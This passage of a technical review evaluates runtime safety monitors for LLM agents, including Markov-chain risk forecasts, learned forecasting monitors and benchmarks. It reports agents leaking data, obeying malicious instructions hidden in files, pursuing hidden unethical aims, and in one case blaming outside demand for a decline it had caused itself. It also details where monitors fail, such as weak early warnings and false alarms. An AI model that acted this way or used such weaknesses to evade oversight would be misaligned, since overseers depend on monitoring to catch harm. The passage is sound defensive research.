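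Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge another problem with the labels, which is that they depend on which tools the agent used and not on what it wrote. An agent commits a violation under these rules if it reads a customer file and then e-mails a caterer to order lunch, or if it removes every name before sending a summary. The 100% violation rate in communication tasks may therefore be too high, and some of the judge's "misses" may have been correct. The monitor had an advantage because it relies on the same classification of tools as the labels.

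Because the rules are fixed, a monitor that tracks the state can catch these violations without a forecast. When the agent proposes the e-mail, the monitor can work out that the next state would be "violated" and block the action. On labels defined this way, that check would catch nearly every violation without false alarms. A forecast adds the 3.7 steps of warning, which are useful if a person needs time to respond or if the agent would otherwise waste work.

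### Does every agent eventually violate?

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation with probability 1, whatever state it starts in. This is mathematically correct, but it follows from how they set up the chain. "Violated" is the only state an agent can't leave, and the agent can reach it from every other state. Any chain like this is certain to end in that state eventually, even if the risk is one in a billion per step.

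Real agents finish their tasks, but the chain has no state for a task that finished safely, so it models a completed run as if the agent were still working. Only 2 of the 67 debugging runs (3%) and 4 of the 90 administration runs (4%) had a violation before they ended.

Adding that state changes the answer completely. Suppose an agent violates with probability $p$ at each step, finishes safely with probability $q$, and otherwise continues. The probability that it ever violates is then

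$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

With $p = 0.002$ and $q = 0.12$, a run lasts about eight steps on average and the probability of harm is 1.6%, not 100%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models whether agents succeed at their tasks, also uses chains with both success and failure as final states. When a run is cut off early, its method counts only the moves observed up to that point, so no assumption is needed about how the run would have ended.

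The missing state also affects the five-step figures, which assume that the agent continues for five more steps and so overstate the risk for an agent about to finish. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents stop in practice and that the relevant figure is the risk within the expected length of the task. The claim is closer to true for an agent that runs continuously, but it still depends on the risk per step never falling to zero.

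### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot asked to cook dinner. The robot turns on the stove, then gets a request to fetch a package from the porch. The safety rule is that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Going to the porch is harmless at first, but the risk grows the longer the robot stays away.

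ProbGuard describes the situation using facts that are either true or false, in this case whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed. Each combination of these facts is a state. An expert rules out impossible states and transitions, and the software estimates the probabilities of the remaining transitions from recorded runs. Before each decision, it calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe from then on. If that probability is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt. A higher $\theta$ therefore makes the monitor stricter, the reverse of SafetyDrift's threshold.

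Plain counting would give a probability of zero to anything that hasn't happened yet. ProbGuard avoids this by adding one imaginary observation to every possible transition, a technique called Laplace smoothing:

$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of possible next states. Suppose a robot has been in some state 20 times, could have moved to four others, and never moved to the unsafe one. The estimated risk is then $1/24$, or about 4%. After only two visits it would be $1/6$, or 17%, nearly all of which comes from the formula and not from the robot's behaviour. An operator who receives an alarm should check how often the agent has been in that state before.

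The method comes with a statistical guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the estimated probability $\hat{s}$ of staying safe is close to the true probability $s$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{s} - s| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate how many runs the guarantee requires for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. A weaker form, which they consider practical for driving, requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. The stronger form requires between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the results. Even with enough runs, the allowed error of ten percentage points would be far too large for a monitor meant to act at a risk of 1%.

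The guarantee also assumes that the states contain everything relevant about the past. In the stove example they don't, because a robot that left one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so the chain assigns both the same risk. For traffic rules, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues solve this by adding a countdown to the state, so a car that must stop within ten seconds is in a different state for each tenth of a second remaining. The same fix would work for the stove, but it needs more states and therefore more data.

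The driving version of ProbGuard was tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At $\theta = 0.3$, it raised no alarms on safe drives and predicted the violations in all seven scenarios, up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But the warning time varied a lot. For the same rule about stopping at a red light, it was 13.41 seconds in one scenario and 0.01 seconds in another, which is too short to act on.

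At $\theta = 0.7$, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive at that setting, so the early warning doesn't show that it can tell dangerous drives from safe ones. In the same scenario, the warning at $\theta = 0.3$ came 12.57 seconds ahead, which is the more useful figure.

The household test used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. It shows what each setting costs:

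| Response to a low chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Per 100 tasks, the strictest setting prevents 38 unsafe runs but reduces completed tasks by 49. Warning the agent prevents 27 unsafe runs and reduces completed tasks by 12. Warning also prevents more unsafe runs and loses fewer completed tasks than stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.5. So the choice between warning and stopping the agent matters at least as much as the threshold.

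ProbGuard normally calculates the risk that the agent will *ever* become unsafe. Unless the chain includes a safe ending, this has the same weakness as SafetyDrift's claim about eventual violations. The software can also calculate the risk within a fixed number of steps, which is the better choice for most agents.

Evidence for such monitors is still limited. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) included only one study of probabilistic safety, ProbGuard.

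### Harms that never appear in the records

A chain learned from well-behaved agents gives little information about badly behaved ones. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, Baheri and Wei (2026) demonstrated this with a simulated file system. They recorded 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never did anything dangerous, then built several monitors from the records. One monitor treated the frequencies in those records as exact probabilities. It certified a risk of zero, blocked nothing, and failed every time against an agent trying to cause harm.

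Their own monitor calculates the highest risk of harm, consistent with the records, that any agent using only permitted actions could create within a fixed number of steps $T$. If nobody has tried an action in some state, the monitor uses the worst possible result in its calculation and blocks the action if it could lead to harm. The monitor also has a safe final state, which the agent reaches by handing over to a person. To build the monitor, an engineer has to list every possible result of every action, because the guarantee fails if one is missing.

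This monitor had to block only 4.2% of the combinations of state and action. Baheri and Wei tested it with a scripted agent and six configurations of small language models, and hid malicious instructions in a file in about a quarter of the runs. None of the 1,050 runs ended unsafely, which by the rule of three puts the average risk below about 0.3%. On the largest model, 31 of 39 attacks succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded with it. The model still tried to delete the files named in the hidden instructions, but the monitor blocked every attempt, and the model completed as many tasks as it did without the monitor.

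They also calculated how much the risk bound rises if the past matters more than the chain assumes. Let $\eta$ be the most that an agent's history can change the probabilities of the next step, adding up the changes over all possible next states. Over $T$ steps, the bound rises by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}T\eta$. With $\eta = 0.02$ and ten steps, this is ten percentage points, twice the total risk of 5% that they allowed in the file system. With 100 steps, the bound could reach 100% and would be uninformative. Long horizons therefore need states that capture the relevant history much better than short horizons do.

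Operators can test for this problem but can't rule it out. When Baheri and Wei deleted the record of whether the agent had received confirmation, they found that history mattered in four of the seven cases their test could check. History also clearly mattered in SafetyDrift, where using the previous state as well as the current one raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75% to 82%, although the monitor's detection and false positive rates stayed the same.

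### Choosing the horizon and the threshold together

An operator should first ask whether the monitor needs a forecast. If the monitor can recognise a harmful action when the agent proposes it, and blocking it then would prevent the harm, a good record of the past is enough. A forecast is needed when the last moment is too late to prevent the harm, as with a car about to crash.

Where a forecast is necessary, the rule on when to act determines the horizon, $h$, which has to cover the steps the agent will take until the next useful check and the response to it are complete. If an agent takes ten steps a minute, a person checks its work every four minutes, and stopping it takes one more minute, $h$ is 50. If nobody will check before the run ends, $h$ is the number of steps remaining.

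A shorter horizon can allow a large total risk. For the agent with $p = 0.002$, a monitor with a five-step horizon and a 1% threshold would pass every action, because the risk over the next five steps is always just below 1%. Yet 63% of the agent's 500-step runs would include a violation. To keep the risk of a whole run at 1%, the five-step threshold would have to be about 0.01%.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* makes a similar argument about uncertain checks. Suppose a classifier gives each of 20 documents a 4% chance of containing personal data, and the monitor allows anything under 5%. Every document passes, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one contains personal data is 56%. If we don't know how they are related, it could be as high as 80%. The paper therefore recommends calculating an upper limit on the risk for the whole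 trajectory.

Holding an action is worthwhile when the risk of harm within the horizon is above the threshold $c/L$, where $c$ is the cost of the hold and $L$ is the cost of the harm it would prevent. If a hold takes €5 of a developer's time and a faulty server configuration costs €1,000, the threshold is 0.5%. This assumes that the hold always prevents the harm and that the monitor won't get a later chance to prevent it. If it will get one, the horizon should end there.

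False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, independent of the other steps, it will interrupt 39% of harmless 50-step runs. Operators should therefore measure false alarms per run. *DreamGuard* does this by setting its threshold from the highest score in each safe run, and it reached 96.3% detection at 3.7% false positives on SafetyDrift's data.

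SafetyDrift's results suggest a different approach for each type of task. In communication tasks, the five-step risk was at least 85% from a mild state onwards, so nearly any sensible threshold would flag every run. A forecast therefore adds little, and it is better to let the agent work and hold the outgoing message until its contents have been checked.

Technical tasks have the opposite problem. They would never reach a 50% threshold, and a 0.5% threshold would require more precision than the data can provide. With 6 violations in 157 runs, the true rate per run could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, and the chain has to divide those six violations among several states. Until an operator has many more runs, fixed limits on irreversible commands are more reliable than a probability threshold.

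Forecasts could help most with data handling, where 80 runs had a violation and 20 didn't. But the estimated risk was between 56% and 67% from every state, so no threshold could separate the two groups well. A better chain would need states that record what the agent has put into its files, such as whether an export still contains customers' names.

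## Forecasting consequences with learned models

Unlike a Markov chain, which can use only what an engineer has put into its states, a learned model works from the text of the trajectory, so it can respond to details that nobody listed in advance. Several predictive monitors of this kind appeared in 2026, and in most of their developers' tests they stopped more harm than monitors that judge only the proposed action. But their forecasts help mainly in the last few steps before the harm, and the tests end when the agent's task ends.

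### Forecasts in words and in numbers

A world model predicts how a situation will change after an action. It can look ten steps ahead by predicting the next state, using that prediction as its next input, and repeating, but each prediction then builds on the errors of the last. If every step has a 90% chance of being right and one mistake spoils everything after it, a ten-step simulation has about a 35% chance of being right. *SafePred*, which describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives another reason to avoid long simulations. An attacker or a change in the environment can introduce a new risk at any step, and a simulation that began earlier may not include it.

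Its monitor therefore prompts a language model to predict two things from the current step. The first is what the action will immediately change on the screen. The second is whether the action will bring the whole task closer to completion, create an obstacle, or do something irreversible. The language model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the user's request, the agent's plan and last seven steps, and a list of safety policies. In the same reply, it names any policy that the action would violate. A fixed formula converts these violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and has to propose a different action.

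Suppose an agent can't get a project to run and wants to upgrade the version of Python, a programming language, that the whole computer uses. The upgrade's immediate effect looks helpful, but other programs on the computer depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the operating system. A language model can predict this without simulating any steps, probably because its training data contains many accounts of people who made the same mistake. Its prediction is thus closer to recognising a familiar error than to working out the future, so it's likely to be weaker at predicting harms that few people have written about.

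*DreamGuard* predicts consequences as numbers instead of words. A small language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network combines these lists into a fixed-size summary of the trajectory, which it updates after every step. The network predicts the summary that would follow the proposed action and calculates two scores from that prediction. The immediate score estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the longer-term score estimates whether the trajectory is leading up to a hazard.

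To train the longer-term score, the developers gave every step a label that fades with its distance from the first hazardous action. For a step $d$ steps before the hazard, the label is

$$y(d) = \begin{cases} e^{-(d-1)/1.5} & \text{if } 1 \le d \le 3,\\ 0 & \text{if } d > 3.\end{cases}$$

The labels are therefore 1.0 one step before the hazard, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and zero for anything earlier. An action four steps before a leak counts as completely safe in training, even if it made the leak possible. The developers tried horizons of two and three steps and chose three because it gave more early warnings without many more false alarms.

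At runtime, the monitor combines the immediate score with two moving averages of the longer-term score, which give less weight to older scores. It holds an action if the combined score exceeds a threshold, which is set using the highest score from each of a set of safe runs. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold would be the 95th lowest of these 99 scores. A new safe run from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding the threshold. This guarantee doesn't hold for a different kind of task.

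*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor called VANGUARD to write three to six sentences about what the agent will probably do next and what will immediately result. VANGUARD then reads this forecast together with the trajectory so far and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the "unsafe" label blocks the action.

The training data consisted of 75,180 partial trajectories from simulated runs, with labels and summaries of what happened next, both written by GPT-5.5. For each partial trajectory, the model produced eight forecasts and judged the run eight times from each. A forecast $S$ earned the reward

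$$r(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Sim}(S, s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(S),$$

where $\text{Sim}(S,s)$ measures how well it agrees with the summary $s$ of the real continuation, and $u(S)$ is the average score of the eight judgements that relied on it.

Xiong and colleagues got better results when the reward combined accuracy and usefulness than when it used either alone. They measured attack success, the share of test cases in which the harmful outcome occurs despite the monitor, and the share of harmless tasks the agent still completed. With the reward for accuracy alone, attack success averaged 14.5% and the agent completed 35% of harmless tasks. With the reward for usefulness alone, attack success averaged 12.9% and the agent completed 39%. Weighting the two equally lowered attack success to 7.2% and raised completion to 68%. Raising the weight on usefulness to three quarters cut attack success further,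 to 3.4%, but the agent completed only 46% of harmless tasks.

### How much the forecast adds

SafePred tested its monitor against long-term risks on 44 tasks selected from OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-using agents. In each task, the agent could make later problems harder to detect, open a hidden security hole, weaken human review, or satisfy a measure of success instead of the real goal. The agent was GPT-4o, an older model. It complied with the safety policies in 41 of the 44 tasks (93.2%) without a monitor and in all 44 with the monitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

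A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also achieved 100% compliance, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. The case for the forecast therefore depends on how many tasks the agent can complete safely. The published table contains an error in this figure. It gives a success rate of 35.0% on the long-term tasks, which is impossible with 44 tasks, since 15 successes would be 34.1% and 16 would be 36.4%. However, 35.0% matches the success rate on all 100 tasks in the test. Of those 35 successes, 24 were on short-term tasks, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25.0%. Without a monitor, the agent completed 10. On long-term tasks, the forecast therefore produced a measured benefit of three more compliant runs and one more completed task.

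The developers also removed the long-term description and kept the rest of the monitor. Compliance and success on these tasks fell back to their levels without any monitor. This suggests that the description was responsible for the improvement, but it amounted to only a few tasks. A language model judged compliance as soon as each task ended, and no intruder ever exploited one of the security holes. The test therefore shows whether the agent broke a policy, but the delayed harm is assumed.

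VANGUARD provides better evidence. Xiong and colleagues compared versions of it on three benchmarks: AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in tool results; AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over many turns; and LPS-Bench, where the danger comes from planning a computer task badly.

| Version of the monitor | Attack success, average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 43.2% |
| Trained without forecasting | 14.9% |
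| Trained with forecasting, but no forecast when running | 12.3% |
| Full version, with its own forecast | 7.2% |
| The real continuation in place of the forecast | 5.2% |

Most of the protection comes from having a trained monitor at all. Adding the forecast lowers attack success from 12.3% to 7.2%, about 70% of the improvement that a perfect forecast (the run's real continuation) would bring. It also makes the monitor less obstructive, since the agent completed 68% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with the forecast and 56% without it. Even with the real continuation, 5.2% of attacks succeed because the monitor misclassifies the run, so a better forecast wouldn't stop them. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The real continuation also stops at the end of the run, so even this perfect forecast contains nothing about the following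 week.

In DreamGuard, the longer-term score mainly made the monitor more selective. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark of data leaks, unauthorised access and similar attacks, removing that score raised detection from 77% to 83% but raised false positives from 10% to 25%. Removing it also reduced the share of unsafe runs with a warning before the hazardous step from 35% to 26%.

The developers also ran several monitors alongside a GPT-5.1 agent as it worked through 100 cases from the same benchmark. With DreamGuard, 35 of the 48 dangerous cases ended safely, slightly more than the 32 with TS-Guard, which checks each action without a forecast. With no monitor, 9 ended safely. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless cases with either monitor.

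### How early the warnings come

DreamGuard detected 96.3% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 3.7% of safe runs in tests on SafetyDrift's dataset, which also supplied DreamGuard's training data. Its warnings came an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard. The two percentages are consistent with detecting 26 of 27 unsafe runs and flagging 1 of 27 safe runs. With so few runs, the true false positive rate could be as high as 19%.

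The average warning time of 3.63 steps is surprisingly long, because the training labels assign no risk to steps more than three before a violation. The monitor may be responding partly to the type of task, which it can infer from the user's instruction and which alone predicts most violations in this dataset. If so, it would raise the alarm early in a communication task whatever the agent was doing, and the long warning time would be weak evidence that it can follow a developing risk.

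One published example also raises doubts about whether the monitor can warn early. An agent had to replace a software package with a security flaw. The risk score rose to 0.34 when the agent read the security report, then fell to 0.007 one step before the hazard, where the training label would have been 1.0. It jumped to 0.92 at the hazardous step itself, a web request. The monitor held that request before it ran, which matters most, but it gave no advance warning.

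On three other benchmarks, without retraining, the monitor flagged 74–77% of unsafe runs and 10–29% of safe ones. The reported average warning times were 0.27 to 0.61 steps. These figures conflict with the stated definition, which includes only runs with a warning at least one step ahead and so can't give an average below 1. They would make sense if runs without an early warning were counted as zero. In that case, the early warnings on ASSE-Security, which occurred in 35% of unsafe runs, came about 1.75 steps ahead on average. The hazards in these benchmarks are mostly immediate, so there was less to predict.

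Xiong and colleagues tested early warning more directly by limiting how much of each trajectory the monitor could read. Their results also include Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that makes no forecasts. Averaged over the same three benchmarks, attack success was as follows:

| Share of the trajectory seen | VANGUARD | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28.0% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 30.4% |
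| 75% | 12.1% | 29.4% |
| 100% | 7.2% | 29.0% |

After a quarter of the trajectory, the forecasting monitor was no better on average than the classifier. It was slightly ahead on AgentDojo and AgentLAB but well behind on LPS-Bench, where Xiong and colleagues explain that planning mistakes often become recognisable only with later context. Forecasting couldn't make up for evidence that didn't exist yet, but it helped the monitor interpret the evidence it had. The monitor led from the halfway point onward, and its lead was largest when it could read everything up to the current action.

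*PreAct-Bench* (2026) compares how well models and people forecast unethical behaviour, using 1,000 paired ethical and unethical trajectories of five to ten steps. In the unethical ones, the agent has a hidden aim. For example, an agent organising PhD admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. Each step is normal practice, but the agent is preparing to reserve places for chosen candidates. The forecaster reads only the steps before the first openly unethical one and predicts how the trajectory will end. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 1, averaged over five subject areas.

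| Forecaster | All steps before the unethical one | First 40% of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.91 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Always answering "unethical" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.22 | 0.04 |

People did best, but the comparison favored them. They judged a sample of 40 out of every 200 trajectories, and the developers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed with each other only moderately. GPT-5-mini also had an advantage because it wrote the trajectories. Models newer than GPT-5.4 would probably come closer to human performance.

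Most models lost nearly all their ability to predict the outcome when they could read only the first two to four steps. GPT-4o did better with less information, which is hard to explain as foresight. The developers removed giveaway phrases such as "frame as" from the steps, but the machine-written text may contain other clues unrelated to the agent's plan.

Binary forecasts got worse when a model reasoned before answering. Qwen3-30B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.59. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind the missed cases and attributed most of them to either checking the steps one at a time or accepting a procedure because it looked official. A long look-back window doesn't help a monitor that scores each step separately, even with the whole history available, unless its instructions or training make it consider the steps together.

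*PreAct-Bench* also measured how certain the models were by asking for each forecast ten times and counting the answers that predicted harm. Most models, including GPT-5.4, gave nearly all-or-nothing results, while people's ratings were spread fairly evenly across the scale. If almost every score is close to 0% or 100%, an operator who moves the threshold from 5% to 20% changes very little, and a score of 100% doesn't mean that harm is certain.

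### The delay per check

Forecasts also take time. DreamGuard needed 25 milliseconds per check on average, whereas SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same comparison. Over a run of 50 steps, that is about one second compared with roughly six minutes or more. In SafePred's own tests on OS-Harm, the monitor roughly tripled the average running time and nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

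The slower forecast wasn't more accurate in that comparison. On SafetyDrift's data, SafePred flagged 37% of the violating runs and 44% of the safe ones, which is worse than guessing. However, DreamGuard's developers ran this test, and SafePred was working outside its usual setting. It is built to take a screen description and written policies as input, while the labels in this dataset depend on which tools an agent has combined.

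A monitor that takes several seconds per check can still stop a harm that is weeks away, but the delay adds up because the monitor has to check every action, including the great majority that are harmless. An operator could instead have a faster monitor check everything and send only its alarms to the slow one. At eight seconds per check, the slow monitor would need about 178 hours of running time to check every action in 10,000 runs of eight steps each, but less than an hour to check 380 alarms. The combination improves accuracy only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and it can't catch harms that the fast one missed.

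### Consequences that take weeks

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) tested whether agents can deal with effects that take weeks to appear. It put language models in charge of buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. The study tested agents, not monitors, but a monitor built on the same kind of model would also need to connect a present loss with something that happened weeks ago.

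Each run covers 90 days. Every morning the model has the business records and its own notes, but no memory of the previous day's conversation. Each of the six businesses has three versions that look identical on the first day. In the normal version, customers keep ordering whatever happens. In the customer-loss version, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries order less in later weeks, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce their orders by two thirds. The third version adds a supplier who becomes unreliable from day 21. The model can cover a shortfall by buying locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price, an immediate expense that protects later orders.

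Across 859 runs with 16 models, only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 earned more on average than a fixed ordering rule. The rule earned $6,412 per quarter and the best model earned $7,749, while a script based on what experienced wholesalers do earned $10,795.

Bansal and colleagues then examined 323 runs by nine of the models in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of them (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own incomplete deliveries. In 12 (3.7%), it also protected all its customers within three days of writing this. Grok 4.7 noted the connection in 26 runs but never protected all its customers within three days of doing so. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the decline on outside demand, and it began protecting customers on day 71. The 3.7% figure somewhat understates the models' ability, because an agent that protected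 its customers from the start had no drop in orders to explain.

Even when the agent wrote down a forecast, it often made little use of it. In 107 of 136 cases, the agent stocked less than 60% of the demand it had predicted in its own notes. Bansal and colleagues replayed 50 episodes in which the notes called for more stock and placed the orders, and the business did better. They also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by letting it continue from recorded situations. On a business it hadn't trained on, the model identified the effects of empty shelves about as often as before (86% compared with 85%), but it cancelled its customer protection once per quarter instead of about six times. Whether this raised profits remained uncertain. These results are a reason to connect a monitor's forecast to a hold or a required change of plan, because an agent may agree with a warning and still carry on.

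The matched versions would also be useful for testing monitors. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 extended its protection by 13 percentage points in the version where customers react, but by 26 points in the normal version, so the first increase isn't evidence that it learned from experience. Similarly, a monitor that raises as many alarms in the normal version as in the harmful one hasn't detected the delayed harm, however early its alarms come.

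### Why rare, distant harms produce mostly false alarms

Most of these tests contain roughly as many harmful cases as harmless ones, or at least a large share of them. In real use, harmful cases are much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. If a share $\pi$ of all runs is harmful, and a monitor flags a share $S$ of the harmful runs and a share $F$ of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are correct is

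$$\frac{\pi S}{\pi S + (1-\pi)F}.$$

*PreAct-Bench* gives the example of a detector that is right about 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones. If 8% of cases are harmful, only 44% of its alarms are correct.

Delayed harms may be far rarer than that. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs will eventually cause one. A monitor with DreamGuard's best results (96.3% detection, 3.7% false positives) would flag about 10 harmful runs and 370 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 39 would be correct.

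Extending the horizon may weaken the forecast, but none of the studies above measured how one monitor's detection and false positive rates change with the horizon. The second row of the table instead uses DreamGuard's results on Agent Security Bench, one of the unfamiliar benchmarks, where it detected 74.2% of unsafe runs with a 13.6% false positive rate. A longer horizon also includes more harms, which makes each alarm more likely to be right, so the last row doubles the number of harms.

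| Forecast | Harmful runs in 10,000 | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, strong evidence | 10 | 10 | 370 | 2.5% |
| Distant, weaker evidence | 10 | 7 | 1,359 | 0.5% |
| Distant, with twice as many harms | 20 | 15 | 1,357 | 1.1% |

Even with twice as many harms to find, the distant forecast produces more than 90 alarms for each real one. At five minutes per alarm, the reviewers' workload rises from about 32 hours to 114. Each alarm would also be harder to judge, because the action looks harmless and nothing has happened yet to show otherwise.

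Improving detection would barely help, because the 1,359 false alarms would remain even if the monitor flagged every harmful run. For half of the alarms to be correct when 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, the false positive rate has to be about 0.1%. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on *PreAct-Bench*, although it missed 31% of the unethical trajectories. But even no false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases would be compatible with a false positive rate as high as 0.3%, and at that rate only about one alarm in five would be correct.

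A monitor can be useful even if few of its alarms are correct. By the $c/L$ threshold for holding an action, a €5 hold with a 2.5% chance of being right is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than about €200. At 0.5%, the harm has to cost more than about €900. A distant forecast can therefore justify an automatic step that costs very little, such as making a backup, even when it is far too unreliable to justify interrupting a person.

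### How long "long-term" is

In these tests, "long-term" means seconds or a few steps. DreamGuard's training labels cover three steps, and its best average warning comes 3.63 steps ahead. For an agent that takes ten steps a minute, those are 18 and about 22 seconds. The trajectories in *PreAct-Bench* have at most ten steps. VANGUARD forecasts the agent's next actions and their immediate results. SafePred's long-term description covers no fixed period, but a judge assesses the outcome as soon as the task ends. Only the wholesaler study follows consequences for weeks, and it tests agents rather than monitors, in a simulation.

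The amount of history a monitor sees can limit it as much as its forecast does. Xiong and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets up graphics software on a computer and later, for a different task, is about to install a new driver that would break the software. A monitor can foresee this only if its input includes the earlier setup. But VANGUARD's training settings cut the trajectory to at most 6,000 characters, roughly two pages of text. If the setup falls outside that limit, the monitor can't connect it with the new driver.

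A warning of about 20 seconds gives software enough time to hold an action, save a copy or ask the agent for another plan. By the rule $C + R < P$, an operator shouldn't count such a warning as time for human review if the reviewer needs several minutes to respond.

For harms that are months away, it's more promising to use a monitor like SafePred to recognise known causes. For the deleted access logs, that would mean adding a policy against deleting the last copy.

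## Counting exposure that builds up over time

Some harms come from a hundred small actions, any one of which would have been safe alone. A policy can't prevent these harms by forbidding a single action, as it can when it forbids an agent to delete the last copy of a log. A monitor instead needs a record of cumulative exposure, the total of a risky quantity over time, such as drug doses, permissions granted or money committed. Keeping this total requires no forecast, but it is hard to decide how much each action should count and when old exposure should drop out.

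### Lifetime limits for a cancer drug

Doxorubicin is an anthracycline, a group of drugs that doctors use against breast cancer, lymphoma and many other cancers, and it can damage the heart. The lasting form of this damage worsens over time and cannot be reversed, according to *Cardiovascular Toxicities from Systemic Breast Cancer Therapy*. It usually appears within a year of treatment but can appear ten or more years later. *Role of mitochondria in doxorubicin-mediated cardiotoxicity* reports that about half of patients die within two years once the damage has led to congestive heart failure.

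The risk depends mainly on a patient's total lifetime dose, which doctors measure in milligrams per square metre of body surface. *Neprilysin Inhibition in the Prevention of Anthracycline-Induced Cardiotoxicity* reports how many patients had developed heart failure by each total dose in two studies, by Von Hoff and colleagues (1979) and Swain and colleagues (2003). Pfizer's US prescribing information, *doxorubicin hydrochloride*, gives ranges for cardiomyopathy, a broader category of damage to the heart muscle.

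| Lifetime dose (mg/m²) | Heart failure, 1979 study | Heart failure, 2003 study | Cardiomyopathy, Pfizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | – | – | 1–2% |
| 400 | 3% | 5% | 3–5% |
| 450 | – | – | 5–8% |
| 500 | – | 16% | 6–20% |
| 550 | 7% | 26% | – |
| 700 | 18% | 48% | – |

Suppose a patient receives 50 mg/m² per infusion. By the 2003 figures, each of the first eight infusions adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk on average, and each of the next three adds 7. The eleventh infusion is the same drug at the same dose as the first, so someone checking each infusion on its own would find no reason to refuse it.

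PDR's *Adriamycin PFS*, a drug reference page, gives a maximum lifetime doxorubicin dose of 550 mg/m². *High cumulative doxorubicin dose for advanced soft tissue sarcoma* puts the currently accepted safe dose below 450 mg/m². The risk of heart failure has no obvious jump at either dose, so setting a limit means deciding how much of that risk to accept in return for treating the cancer.

Pfizer also tells doctors to include earlier doses of related drugs in the total, so switching to another anthracycline doesn't reset it. An agent's total should likewise carry over when it starts a new session or switches to a different tool with the same effect. Once a patient's total passes 300 mg/m², doctors should check the heart more often, well before the patient reaches the limit. Chest radiotherapy and some other cancer drugs raise the risk further, so the same total can be more dangerous for one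 patient than another.

### Weighting past doses by their age

A plain sum treats a dose from five years ago like yesterday's. This is roughly right for doxorubicin, but it would be wrong for a sleeping pill that leaves the body within days. Kelly, Salter and Pratt (2023), in *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology*, review a method that handles both cases. It multiplies each past dose by a weight that depends on how long ago the patient took it, then adds up the results:

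$$\text{WCE}(u) = \sum_{t \le u} w(u-t)\,X(t),$$

where $X(t)$ is the dose on day $t$, $u$ is today, and $w(u-t)$ is the weight of a dose taken $u-t$ days ago.

Suppose a patient took 10 mg a day for 30 days and had the last dose 20 days ago. With flat weights of 1, the weighted exposure is 300 mg and will stay there. With recent-heavy weights that reach zero after 10 days, it is already zero. With delayed weights that are zero for the first 40 days and 1 after that, only the ten oldest doses count today, so the exposure is 100 mg. It will rise to 300 mg over the next 20 days even if the patient takes nothing more.

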